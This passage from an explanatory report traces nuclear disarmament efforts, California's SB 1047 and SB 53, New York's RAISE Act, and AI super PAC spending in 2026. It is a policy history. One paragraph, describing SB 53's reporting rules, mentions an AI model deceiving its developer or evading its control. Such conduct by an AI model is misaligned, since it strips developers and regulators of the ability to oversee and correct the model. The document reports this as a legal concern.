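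A few months later Ron McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician and member of an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, proposed copying the campaign against landmines. That campaign had begun in 1992 and won a treaty within five years. Its organisers worked with sympathetic governments outside the usual disarmament talks, brought survivors to meet diplomats and went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. McCoy's colleagues adopted his plan and launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007.

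ICAN also changed the argument. Governments had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and the balance between arsenals, and those terms favoured the countries that had the weapons. Campaigners talked instead about what a single bomb would do to a city and to anyone who tried to treat the wounded. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on these humanitarian effects in 2013 and 2014, and the Red Cross said no aid organisation could cope with such effects.

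In 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted to begin negotiations. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. Only the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. By 2025, 94 countries had signed the treaty, according to Ploughshares, a foundation that supports disarmament.

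The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. Baruch had tried to take away the Soviet veto but failed because he needed Soviet consent to do it. ICAN found a procedure without a veto, but the nuclear-armed states could still refuse to sign.

Supporters of a ban never expected nuclear-armed states to sign at once. *Seismic Impact* (Reed, 2024) describes a plan to build support among countries without nuclear weapons in the hope of pressuring the rest. If most of the world treats the weapons as illegitimate, banks may stop lending to the companies that make them, and voters in allied countries may object to hosting them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but largely avoided using landmines for many years, which suggests that a ban can influence countries outside it.

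Critics reply that the treaty binds only countries that had already given up nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join, and argued that a ban would not address the dangers that make deterrence necessary. Some also fear that a rival treaty will weaken the older one, which has inspectors and includes five nuclear powers. Campaigners answer that those powers weakened it themselves by failing to keep their promise to disarm.

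The landmine ban is also a doubtful model for a nuclear ban, because armies can manage without landmines more easily than governments think they can manage without a nuclear deterrent. A norm that changes what governments say in peacetime may also not survive when they feel threatened. Even the landmine ban lost support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving it. Sweden, which had voted for the nuclear ban in 2017, joined NATO in 2024 and so came under the protection of American nuclear weapons.

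It is too early to rule out a slow effect on opinion. No NATO member has joined the treaty, and no government has cancelled a weapon and cited the stigma as a reason. Either would be stronger evidence of an effect than the number of signatures, since most of the signatories had no weapons to give up.

### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed inspections, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said he wanted a new treaty instead, but no replacement was ready.

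Several earlier agreements had already gone.

| Agreement | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), which limited missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Medium-range missile treaty (1987) | Ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| Comprehensive test ban (1996) | Never in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
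| New START (2010) | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | In force since 2021, but only for its members |

The cuts in weapons have lasted longer than the treaties that helped produce them. Reed puts the world's total at 63,000 warheads in 1985 and about 12,500 in 2024, a fall of 80%. Governments can leave a treaty with a few months' notice, but they need years and a lot of money to replace dismantled warheads. Treaties that constrained the nuclear powers' plans more tightly were less durable than the test ban, which has probably lasted because those powers gave up so little by accepting it.

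Few people were campaigning to save them. Ploughshares reports that funding for disarmament work has fallen sharply, experienced staff have left and some organisations have closed. Cortright and others have called for a "mutual and verifiable halt" to building nuclear weapons, modelled on Forsberg's proposal. Hers required agreement between two countries with roughly equal arsenals. A halt today would also have to include China, which is expanding a much smaller arsenal and has little reason to freeze it while the other two are so far ahead.

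## What changed after California's AI safety bill was vetoed?

Campaigners for AI safety suffered their first major legislative defeat on September 29, 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator. We can compare the two texts line by line, and we can also check the predictions that several people wrote down soon after the veto.

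### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost over $100 million, a size just beyond the leading models of the time. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

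The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required them to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out computing power would have had to check who was buying enough of it to train such a model.

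The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. Courts could also award damages.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill had three sponsors. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode Justice, were worried about catastrophic risks. The third, a progressive group called Economic Security California Action, wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, so that academics could do research without relying on technology companies. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published an account from anonymous supporters, describes the bill as a merger of the two wish lists. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. Anthropic, an AI developer, came to favor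 it after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accuses opponents of lying about its contents. For example, the start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". An early version did contain penalties for perjury, but these applied to lying to the state, not to failing to foresee misuse.

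In a poll with neutral wording that both sides eventually agreed on, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto required 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so supporters were six short in the Assembly. California's legislators had not overridden a veto for more than forty years.

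### The veto and the case for it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one was using it for something risky. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

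Many supporters didn't believe Governor Newsom's objection that the bill left out small developers, since it had left them out because critics feared it would hurt them. Astral Codex Ten and Transformer both blamed lobbying, particularly by Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor close to Newsom. Neither could show what had changed Newsom's mind, or whether he had ever meant to sign. Campaigners' next step depended on his motive, because they could answer a sincere objection by rewriting the bill but would need more political pressure if it was a pretext.

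Critics also made a serious case against the bill. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, argued that it would have held developers responsible for what other people did with a general-purpose technology, like penalising carmakers for road accidents. He thought delay would also lead to deaths by slowing research into drugs and rare diseases. Others feared that companies would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, or that auditors would have to enforce best practices that didn't yet exist. Some thought national security was the federal government's responsibility.

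Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, reply that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. In their view the bill mostly spelled out what that care involved, although it would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test its models. Bailey's comparison helps his side less than it seems to, because American carmakers do pay for accidents caused by defects. It is harder to decide whether a model that helps a terrorist is more like a defective car or a sound one that someone drives badly.

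Astral Codex Ten tried to test the claim that the bill would have devastated the industry. Prediction markets had given it about a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' share prices by roughly a third of whatever damage investors expected. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to devastate the largest firms, but much weaker evidence about start-ups and developers of open models, which are mostly not publicly traded.

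### Three ways to try again

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, thought Newsom was right to veto the bill. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he complained that the bill covered so much that public debate barely touched its rules for data centres. He suggested splitting it into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seeking agreement on each. Astral Codex Ten replied that supporters had already watered the bill down and the industry had fought it anyway, so Ball needed to show that a smaller bill would win anyone over.

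Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about existential risk should instead join "a popular front" for a much broader bill that combined SB 1047 with rules that unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation wanted. Such a coalition would have been larger and probably more powerful in Sacramento. Ball thought it would turn AI safety into a general campaign against technology. He pointed out that some of the actors who had supported SB 1047 did not believe in catastrophic risk. Allies like these can help pass a bill, but they may not defend its clauses about catastrophe when somebody offers to trade them away.

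Wiener could also try again with the governor's support. Newsom's term ran until January 2027, so any new statute before then needed either his signature or an override, which had looked out of reach. A few supporters talked of a ballot measure, which would not need his approval. But on the day of the veto Newsom had announced a group of experts to advise on AI, which gave Wiener a possible basis for a bill Newsom would sign. Astral Codex Ten expected nothing from the group and treated the announcement as insincere.

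### The governor's report and SB 53

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, to help lead the work. Supporters of the bill were suspicious, partly because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. The other leaders were Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

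*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that whistleblowers and outside evaluators have legal protection, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents. Newsom had asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and his own experts now argued that evidence should include modelling, simulations and lessons from other industries as well as harms that had already happened.

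Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report appeared. The bill began with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and the Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0. After the report came out, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and opposition returned. The Assembly passed the bill in September with 59 votes in favor, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. SB 53 won 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, but one fewer in the Senate.

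Wiener made many concessions to get the 2025 bill passed. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including dropping independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue at which a company faced the full rules rose from $100 million to $500 million. At least one change made the bill stricter. An earlier analysis by the same committee shows that the bill once defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law sets the figure at 50.

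Ball's advice, the governor's involvement and, to a lesser extent, Wiblin's idea each arguably describe part of what happened. Wiener started with small pieces and built the rest around Newsom's report. California's labour federation and the service employees' union SEIU supported the bill, but their support did not broaden it.

It is hard to say how much the new approach contributed to Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law was particularly important because the federal government had failed to act. Trump had cancelled Biden's order on AI since the veto. Large developers had also got used to publishing safety plans, so the law mostly required them to keep doing so. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes endorsed the law in the same announcement, which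 gave Newsom political cover he had lacked in 2024.

### What campaigners gave up and what they kept

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final law. The table compares it with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with the full duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
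| **Safety plan** | Publish and follow a plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan, with the company choosing most of its contents |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
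| **Audits** | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of training costs, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **Damages** | The attorney general can seek them | None under the law itself |
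| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
| **Updating the rules** | A state agency, with the approval of a new board | The legislature, on the advice of the state's technology department |

The biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company can publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model anyway, as long as its own plan allows it. A company can face a penalty for breaking its plan, so it has a reason to write a vague one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, so damage to the company's reputation is probably the greater threat. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

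Campaigners kept the idea that some AI systems could cause a catastrophe and that the state should know about them. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer. If a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the company must report it even if no one is hurt, unless the deception happened during a test for such behaviour. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company. The summaries are not public, but they can alert officials to a danger before the company releases anything.

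Business groups still thought the law went too far. The state's chamber of commerce and two technology associations told the Assembly committee that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They had a better argument against regulating by company size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build a powerful model. The governor's own experts had also warned against deciding whom to regulate based on the company rather than the model. The revenue test had made the bill easier to pass, but it moved the law further from the expert report's advice and from addressing Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

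### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its author, Assembly member Alex Bores, later ran for Congress. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 did. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

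Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments dropped the ban on release, adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

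California's governor vetoed a strong bill, SB 1047, and signed a weak one, SB 53, a year later. Governor Hochul of New York got a similar result without a veto by bargaining over a bill's text after it had passed. This suggests that the veto of SB 1047 was not essential to the compromise, although SB 53 had by then given Hochul a model to copy. A New York governor can negotiate changes with legislators before signing a bill and have them passed the following year, so Hochul had less need to choose between the bill as passed and no bill.

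### Which forecasts came true?

In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht predicted four kinds of damage to AI safety policy around the world. Politicians elsewhere, Leicht argued, would use the veto as an excuse to do nothing, because if even California would not pass such a law, others could hardly risk it. In the United States, the opposite happened within fifteen months. Abroad, the forecast is harder to judge. In July 2024, Britain's government promised a law on the most powerful models, and a year later it had not introduced one, but it also wanted to stay on good terms with Trump, who opposed such rules.

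Leicht also thought that foreign policymakers would doubt whether anyone could enforce their laws against companies in California. SB 53 shows that the state will regulate its own industry, but it does not commit California to enforcing anyone else's rules. Serious doubts about enforcement arose later, but mainly because the federal government began to threaten state laws, which is a different problem from the one Leicht described.

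Leicht's worry about compute thresholds, which regulate models based on the amount of computation used to train them, has mostly not come true. Newsom had criticised this approach directly, and Leicht expected opponents to cite his criticism whenever a similar bill appeared. Opponents did cite it in the dispute over DeepSeek. Yet Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and Newsom signed a California law with the same 10²⁶ threshold as the bill he had vetoed. New York also kept that figure.

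Leicht was most accurate about polarisation. He thought AI safety would no longer pass as common sense that few had reason to oppose, because the fight over the bill had created an organised opposition that would be ready for the next one. Technology groups did fight SB 53, and by 2026 industry-funded super PACs were spending against candidates who supported AI laws. But Leicht said polarisation would have grown even if Newsom had signed the bill, so it is not clearly a result of the veto. The two sides also do not divide strictly by party or industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, and many Republicans have defended the right of states to regulate AI.

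Supporters of SB 1047 predicted, partly as a warning, that the industry would never get a gentler bill and that people much more hostile to technology would write the next one. They were wrong about SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which were both gentler. The threat was never very credible, because a governor who had vetoed SB 1047 could also veto a harsher bill. The prediction may still come true in Congress, where Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill would go further than SB 1047.

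Astral Codex Ten also predicted an "actual policy victory" the next year or, failing that, in some later year. Supporters got a law in 2025, but it lacked the parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### The fight moves to Washington

While California was rewriting its bill, opponents of state AI laws were trying to block them nationwide. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding so that it would qualify for budget reconciliation.

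Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that a moratorium would undo state laws protecting children and musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to delete the moratorium entirely. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for the deletion once he knew he had lost. But seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium, as had child-safety groups and state attorneys general from both parties.

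This coalition resembled the popular front Wiblin had asked about, although nobody had built it around existential risk. Its members wanted very different laws, which would have made it hard to write a bill together, but they only had to agree that states should stay free to pass their own laws.

Supporters of preemption then tried to put it in the annual defence bill and failed again. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California's remained in force. But the administration could now put pressure on states without Congress, since a state that expects a lawsuit or a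 loss of funds may hesitate to pass another AI law.

SB 53 left room for a national law. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state can let companies follow an equally strict federal system for reporting incidents. It also stops California's cities and counties from regulating catastrophic risks from frontier developers. The state's legislators evidently accepted the industry's complaint about a patchwork of rules, at least within California.

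In 2026 the argument in Congress moved from whether to preempt state laws to what states should get in return. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan was one such bargain. On September 29, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was the second anniversary of the veto and the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

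Wiener had given up independent audits to get SB 53 passed, and fifteen months later the companies were promising them to a president who had tried to stop states from regulating AI. How much these promises achieve depends heavily on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by January 31, 2027. The promises are also weaker than the audit requirement in SB 1047 would have been, because they are voluntary and a company can break them without breaking the law.

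At the start of December 2026, Congress had neither passed a national safety law for the most powerful models nor preempted state safety laws. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November article in Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Preemption also still has support, including from Trahan, a Democrat, and from many companies that now accept national rules but want them to replace the states' rules.

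## What did lost elections change?

Campaigners who want national laws need allies in Congress, and they have twice spent heavily to elect a candidate who would put their cause first. Carrick Flynn, who campaigned on preventing pandemics, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon in 2022. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost another in Manhattan in 2026. Flynn's defeat started an argument about whether to find better candidates or stop running any. After Bores lost, groups on both sides of the AI dispute changed how they spent their money.

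### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Flynn had worked on AI policy and belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In 2022 he ran for an open seat in Oregon's 6th district. His supporters hoped he would help pass President Joe Biden's $65 billion plan against future pandemics. Congress had funded almost none of it because, they thought, no member had made it a priority.

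Most of the advertising came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed. He put roughly $10 million into the race, and viewers sometimes saw three advertisements for Flynn in an hour. Flynn came second of nine candidates, losing to the state legislator Andrea Salinas by about 38% to 19%.

*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a post on the movement's online forum, blamed the loss mostly on things a future candidate could avoid. Flynn grew up in the area but had only moved back in 2020. He had never held office, had few local political connections and had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. The post concluded that he would probably have won if he had first served in local government. Bankman-Fried had also backed more experienced candidates elsewhere, and attempts to portray them as tools of the crypto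 industry had mostly failed. But he gave those candidates far less, so experience may not be the whole explanation.

The author also guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress, perhaps 20% or better, if they committed to a local community and practised speaking to voters. This seems very optimistic after a heavily funded candidate had won half as many votes as his opponent.

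A Democratic organiser from the district replied in the comments that voters had never understood who Flynn was. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, but people asked the organiser what Flynn had actually done. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while more than 750 had given to Salinas. The organiser also objected to Protect Our Future's late attacks on Salinas, one of which presented a $250 contribution from a drug company as if the company were financing her. Such advertisements made government look corrupt, but preventing pandemics depends on people trusting government.

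Both critiques recommend local experience, but for different reasons. The forum post values it mainly because it makes a candidate more credible, while the organiser thought Flynn did not know enough about what Oregonians needed. Someone who served on a school board only to prepare for Congress might become more credible and still not know enough about what residents need.

The post also described it as reassuring that the bad press had focused on crypto and hardly affected effective altruism. Six months later Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, and a jury eventually convicted him of fraud. The movement's dependence on one donor proved more dangerous than anything his opponents had said in Oregon.

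### Electing allies or lobbying officials

Other effective altruists thought the movement should not try to elect its own members at all. A new member of the House has little power. Of 101 new representatives in one recent Congress, only 14 were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Democrats already controlled the House but had not passed their own president's pandemic plan, and Flynn could not have stopped a filibuster in the Senate. Forecasters also expected Republicans to take the House that November, and they did, so Flynn would have been in the minority.

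These critics also worried about making enemies. Nobody was organising against pandemic prevention, so advocates could quietly ask officials of either party to support it. But a candidate's opponents have a reason to attack the candidate's cause. Few effective altruists were on the political right, and most lived in Democratic districts. The critics thought that if effective altruists ran for Congress in large numbers, they would become a faction of the Democratic Party and lose their access to Republicans.

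The best reply to the critics is that lobbying needs somebody in office who will act on it. Many members of Congress supported the pandemic plan, but none pushed hard for it. A committed member can raise a neglected subject whenever colleagues are amending a bill, even without passing one of their own. Flynn's supporters probably overestimated what he could achieve in his first term, but the critics had no detailed explanation of why lobbying had failed to get the plan funded.

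The case for staying out of elections was strongest when a cause had no organised opponents. By 2026 it was weaker for AI safety, which had some very rich organised opponents.

### Why the industry chose Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its main donors were the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It wanted light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws.

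Its model was Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Astral Codex Ten explains that most political donations buy little more than a chance to be heard. But a group known to fund its critics' opponents can influence politicians without spending anything on their races, because they will avoid provoking it. Spending heavily to defeat one politician may be enough to frighten many others.

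In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. Bores, a state assembly member and former engineer at the software company Palantir, was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the group called the effort payback for his work on the RAISE Act. Bores seemed glad of the attention, and told Semafor that the donors "sound terrified" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

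A rival network, Public First, came to his defence. It supports stricter AI rules and has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*) but barred the use of its money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The restriction may matter less than it appears to, since a restricted gift can free a group's other money for campaigning.

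On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39.1%, according to AInauten. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed Lasher, a former Nadler aide. Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, whom Nadler had beaten in a 2022 primary (Fortune, 2026). Lasher was already the favourite, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), so the attacks on Bores may not have decided the race.

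Published totals for the spending range from $21 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they include different groups. The highest comes from Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*.

| Amount | Whose spending it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $8 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Politico |
| $12 million to $15 million | Public First's network, for Bores | Politico, NOTUS and Stan |
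| About $19 million | All super PACs that favor AI safety rules, for Bores | Rogelberg |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First together | Sledge |
| About $27 million | Leading the Future and all the pro-safety super PACs | Rogelberg |
| More than $40 million | All outside groups, whichever candidate they supported | Gioino |

A super PAC that Bloomberg funded spent another $10 million on Lasher. Only the last total includes it.

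### A defeat that neither side celebrated

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for AI safety. He thought the group had shown politicians that somebody would pay to defend them if the industry attacked them, and that its pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Politico that this was spin, which he said people need only when they don't succeed.

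Leading the Future did not celebrate the result either. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores, and a person familiar with its plans said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue the industry group should have backed Bores.

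Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores' rise alone doesn't show how much of it the attacks caused, because little-known candidates often start low and rise as voters learn who they are, and he also had about $19 million of advertising in his favor.

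Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI policy, so losing the seat did campaigners little harm, and winning it would have gained them little, perhaps a committed champion instead of a reliable vote. Spending $19 million on that difference makes sense mainly as a message to other politicians. Carson's claim of a strategic victory therefore depends on whether those politicians became more willing to support AI safety laws, which can't be determined from one primary.

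### What Bores and the industry did next

Bores started a nonprofit in September instead of going straight into another race. He founded it, under the name Who Decides, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, and it tries to unite the organisations Democrats already trust behind a common set of AI policies. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. It planned to work through existing groups in 11 battleground states, and does not spend money on candidates.

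After failing to win a seat, Bores moved closer to what Flynn's critics had recommended, which was to influence politicians whom others had elected. His campaign may have made this easier. Gioino reports that Bores had heard from seven likely presidential contenders since the primary, and from 16 members of Congress in the week after an Anthropic researcher resigned over AI risk. All of them were Democrats, so the new group still risked becoming part of one party.

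Leading the Future shifted towards candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge found that by October 29 only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That figure appears to include Public First's spending, so it does not reflect the industry's caution alone. The two networks had also spent $50.7 million on primaries, so any late spending was a small share of the total.

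The industry's retreat had causes besides the Bores race. Anger about data centres was growing, and staff at OpenAI objected to Brockman's involvement. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation. The super PAC reported no new donations from July to September. Although it had set out to discourage regulation, it also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

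Backing likely winners can still be useful, since they may be grateful. It also raises a group's win rate. CNBC reported that by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

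### The November 2026 midterms

Two newer groups concentrated on defeating candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from technology workers and teachers' unions, mostly opposed politicians whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic campaigns, attacked Republicans over AI. The table shows the latest available figure for each group's spending and what happened in November.

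| Group | Spending | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $28.4 million by mid-October | Lost all three competitive races that Gage lists; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Most of the $44.4 million from groups favoring stricter AI rules | Four Democrats won and four Republicans lost; one Republican senator won |
| Guardrails Alliance | $1.2 million by mid-October | All five politicians it opposed lost |
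| Tomorrow Together | $4 million announced | All six politicians it opposed lost |

Gage puts spending by all AI super PACs at $72.3 million, and Stan, using a different tracker, puts it at $79 million. By both estimates, campaigners for stricter rules outspent the industry, which few people would have predicted when Leading the Future began.

The industry's most expensive competitive loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

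Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. In October, Public First had given $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. The effect of that money is hard to measure because Wiener had represented the city in the state senate for years. He had the local record that Flynn lacked, and he was much better known than Bores had been at the start of his race.

### Separating the money from the wave

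Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November. In a year like that, a group that opposes vulnerable Republicans will have a good record whether or not its advertisements work. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed a combined 11 defeats out of 11, but both had opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only ten targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time without the groups' help. A national wave moves races in the same direction, which makes it even more likely that all nine would lose.

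An election result is weak evidence about the effect of money, as Husted's race shows. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but Brown won. Small AI safety groups could claim to have beaten a much larger spender, but Republicans did badly everywhere that year, which explains the result just as well.

The tenth target, Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles, so a Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. But one race is not enough to show that Guardrails Alliance made the difference.

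A better test would compare similar districts with and without a group's advertisements. Even this would be difficult in 2026, because voters in a district that Tomorrow Together ignored may have heard much the same message from the candidate. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

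A candidate's party also predicted the result better than which network had funded the candidate. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future, which favored lighter regulation than Public First, lost with all three of its Republicans in competitive races. But its Democrat in Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer, whom Public First supported, on a night when many people said voters had turned against the AI industry.

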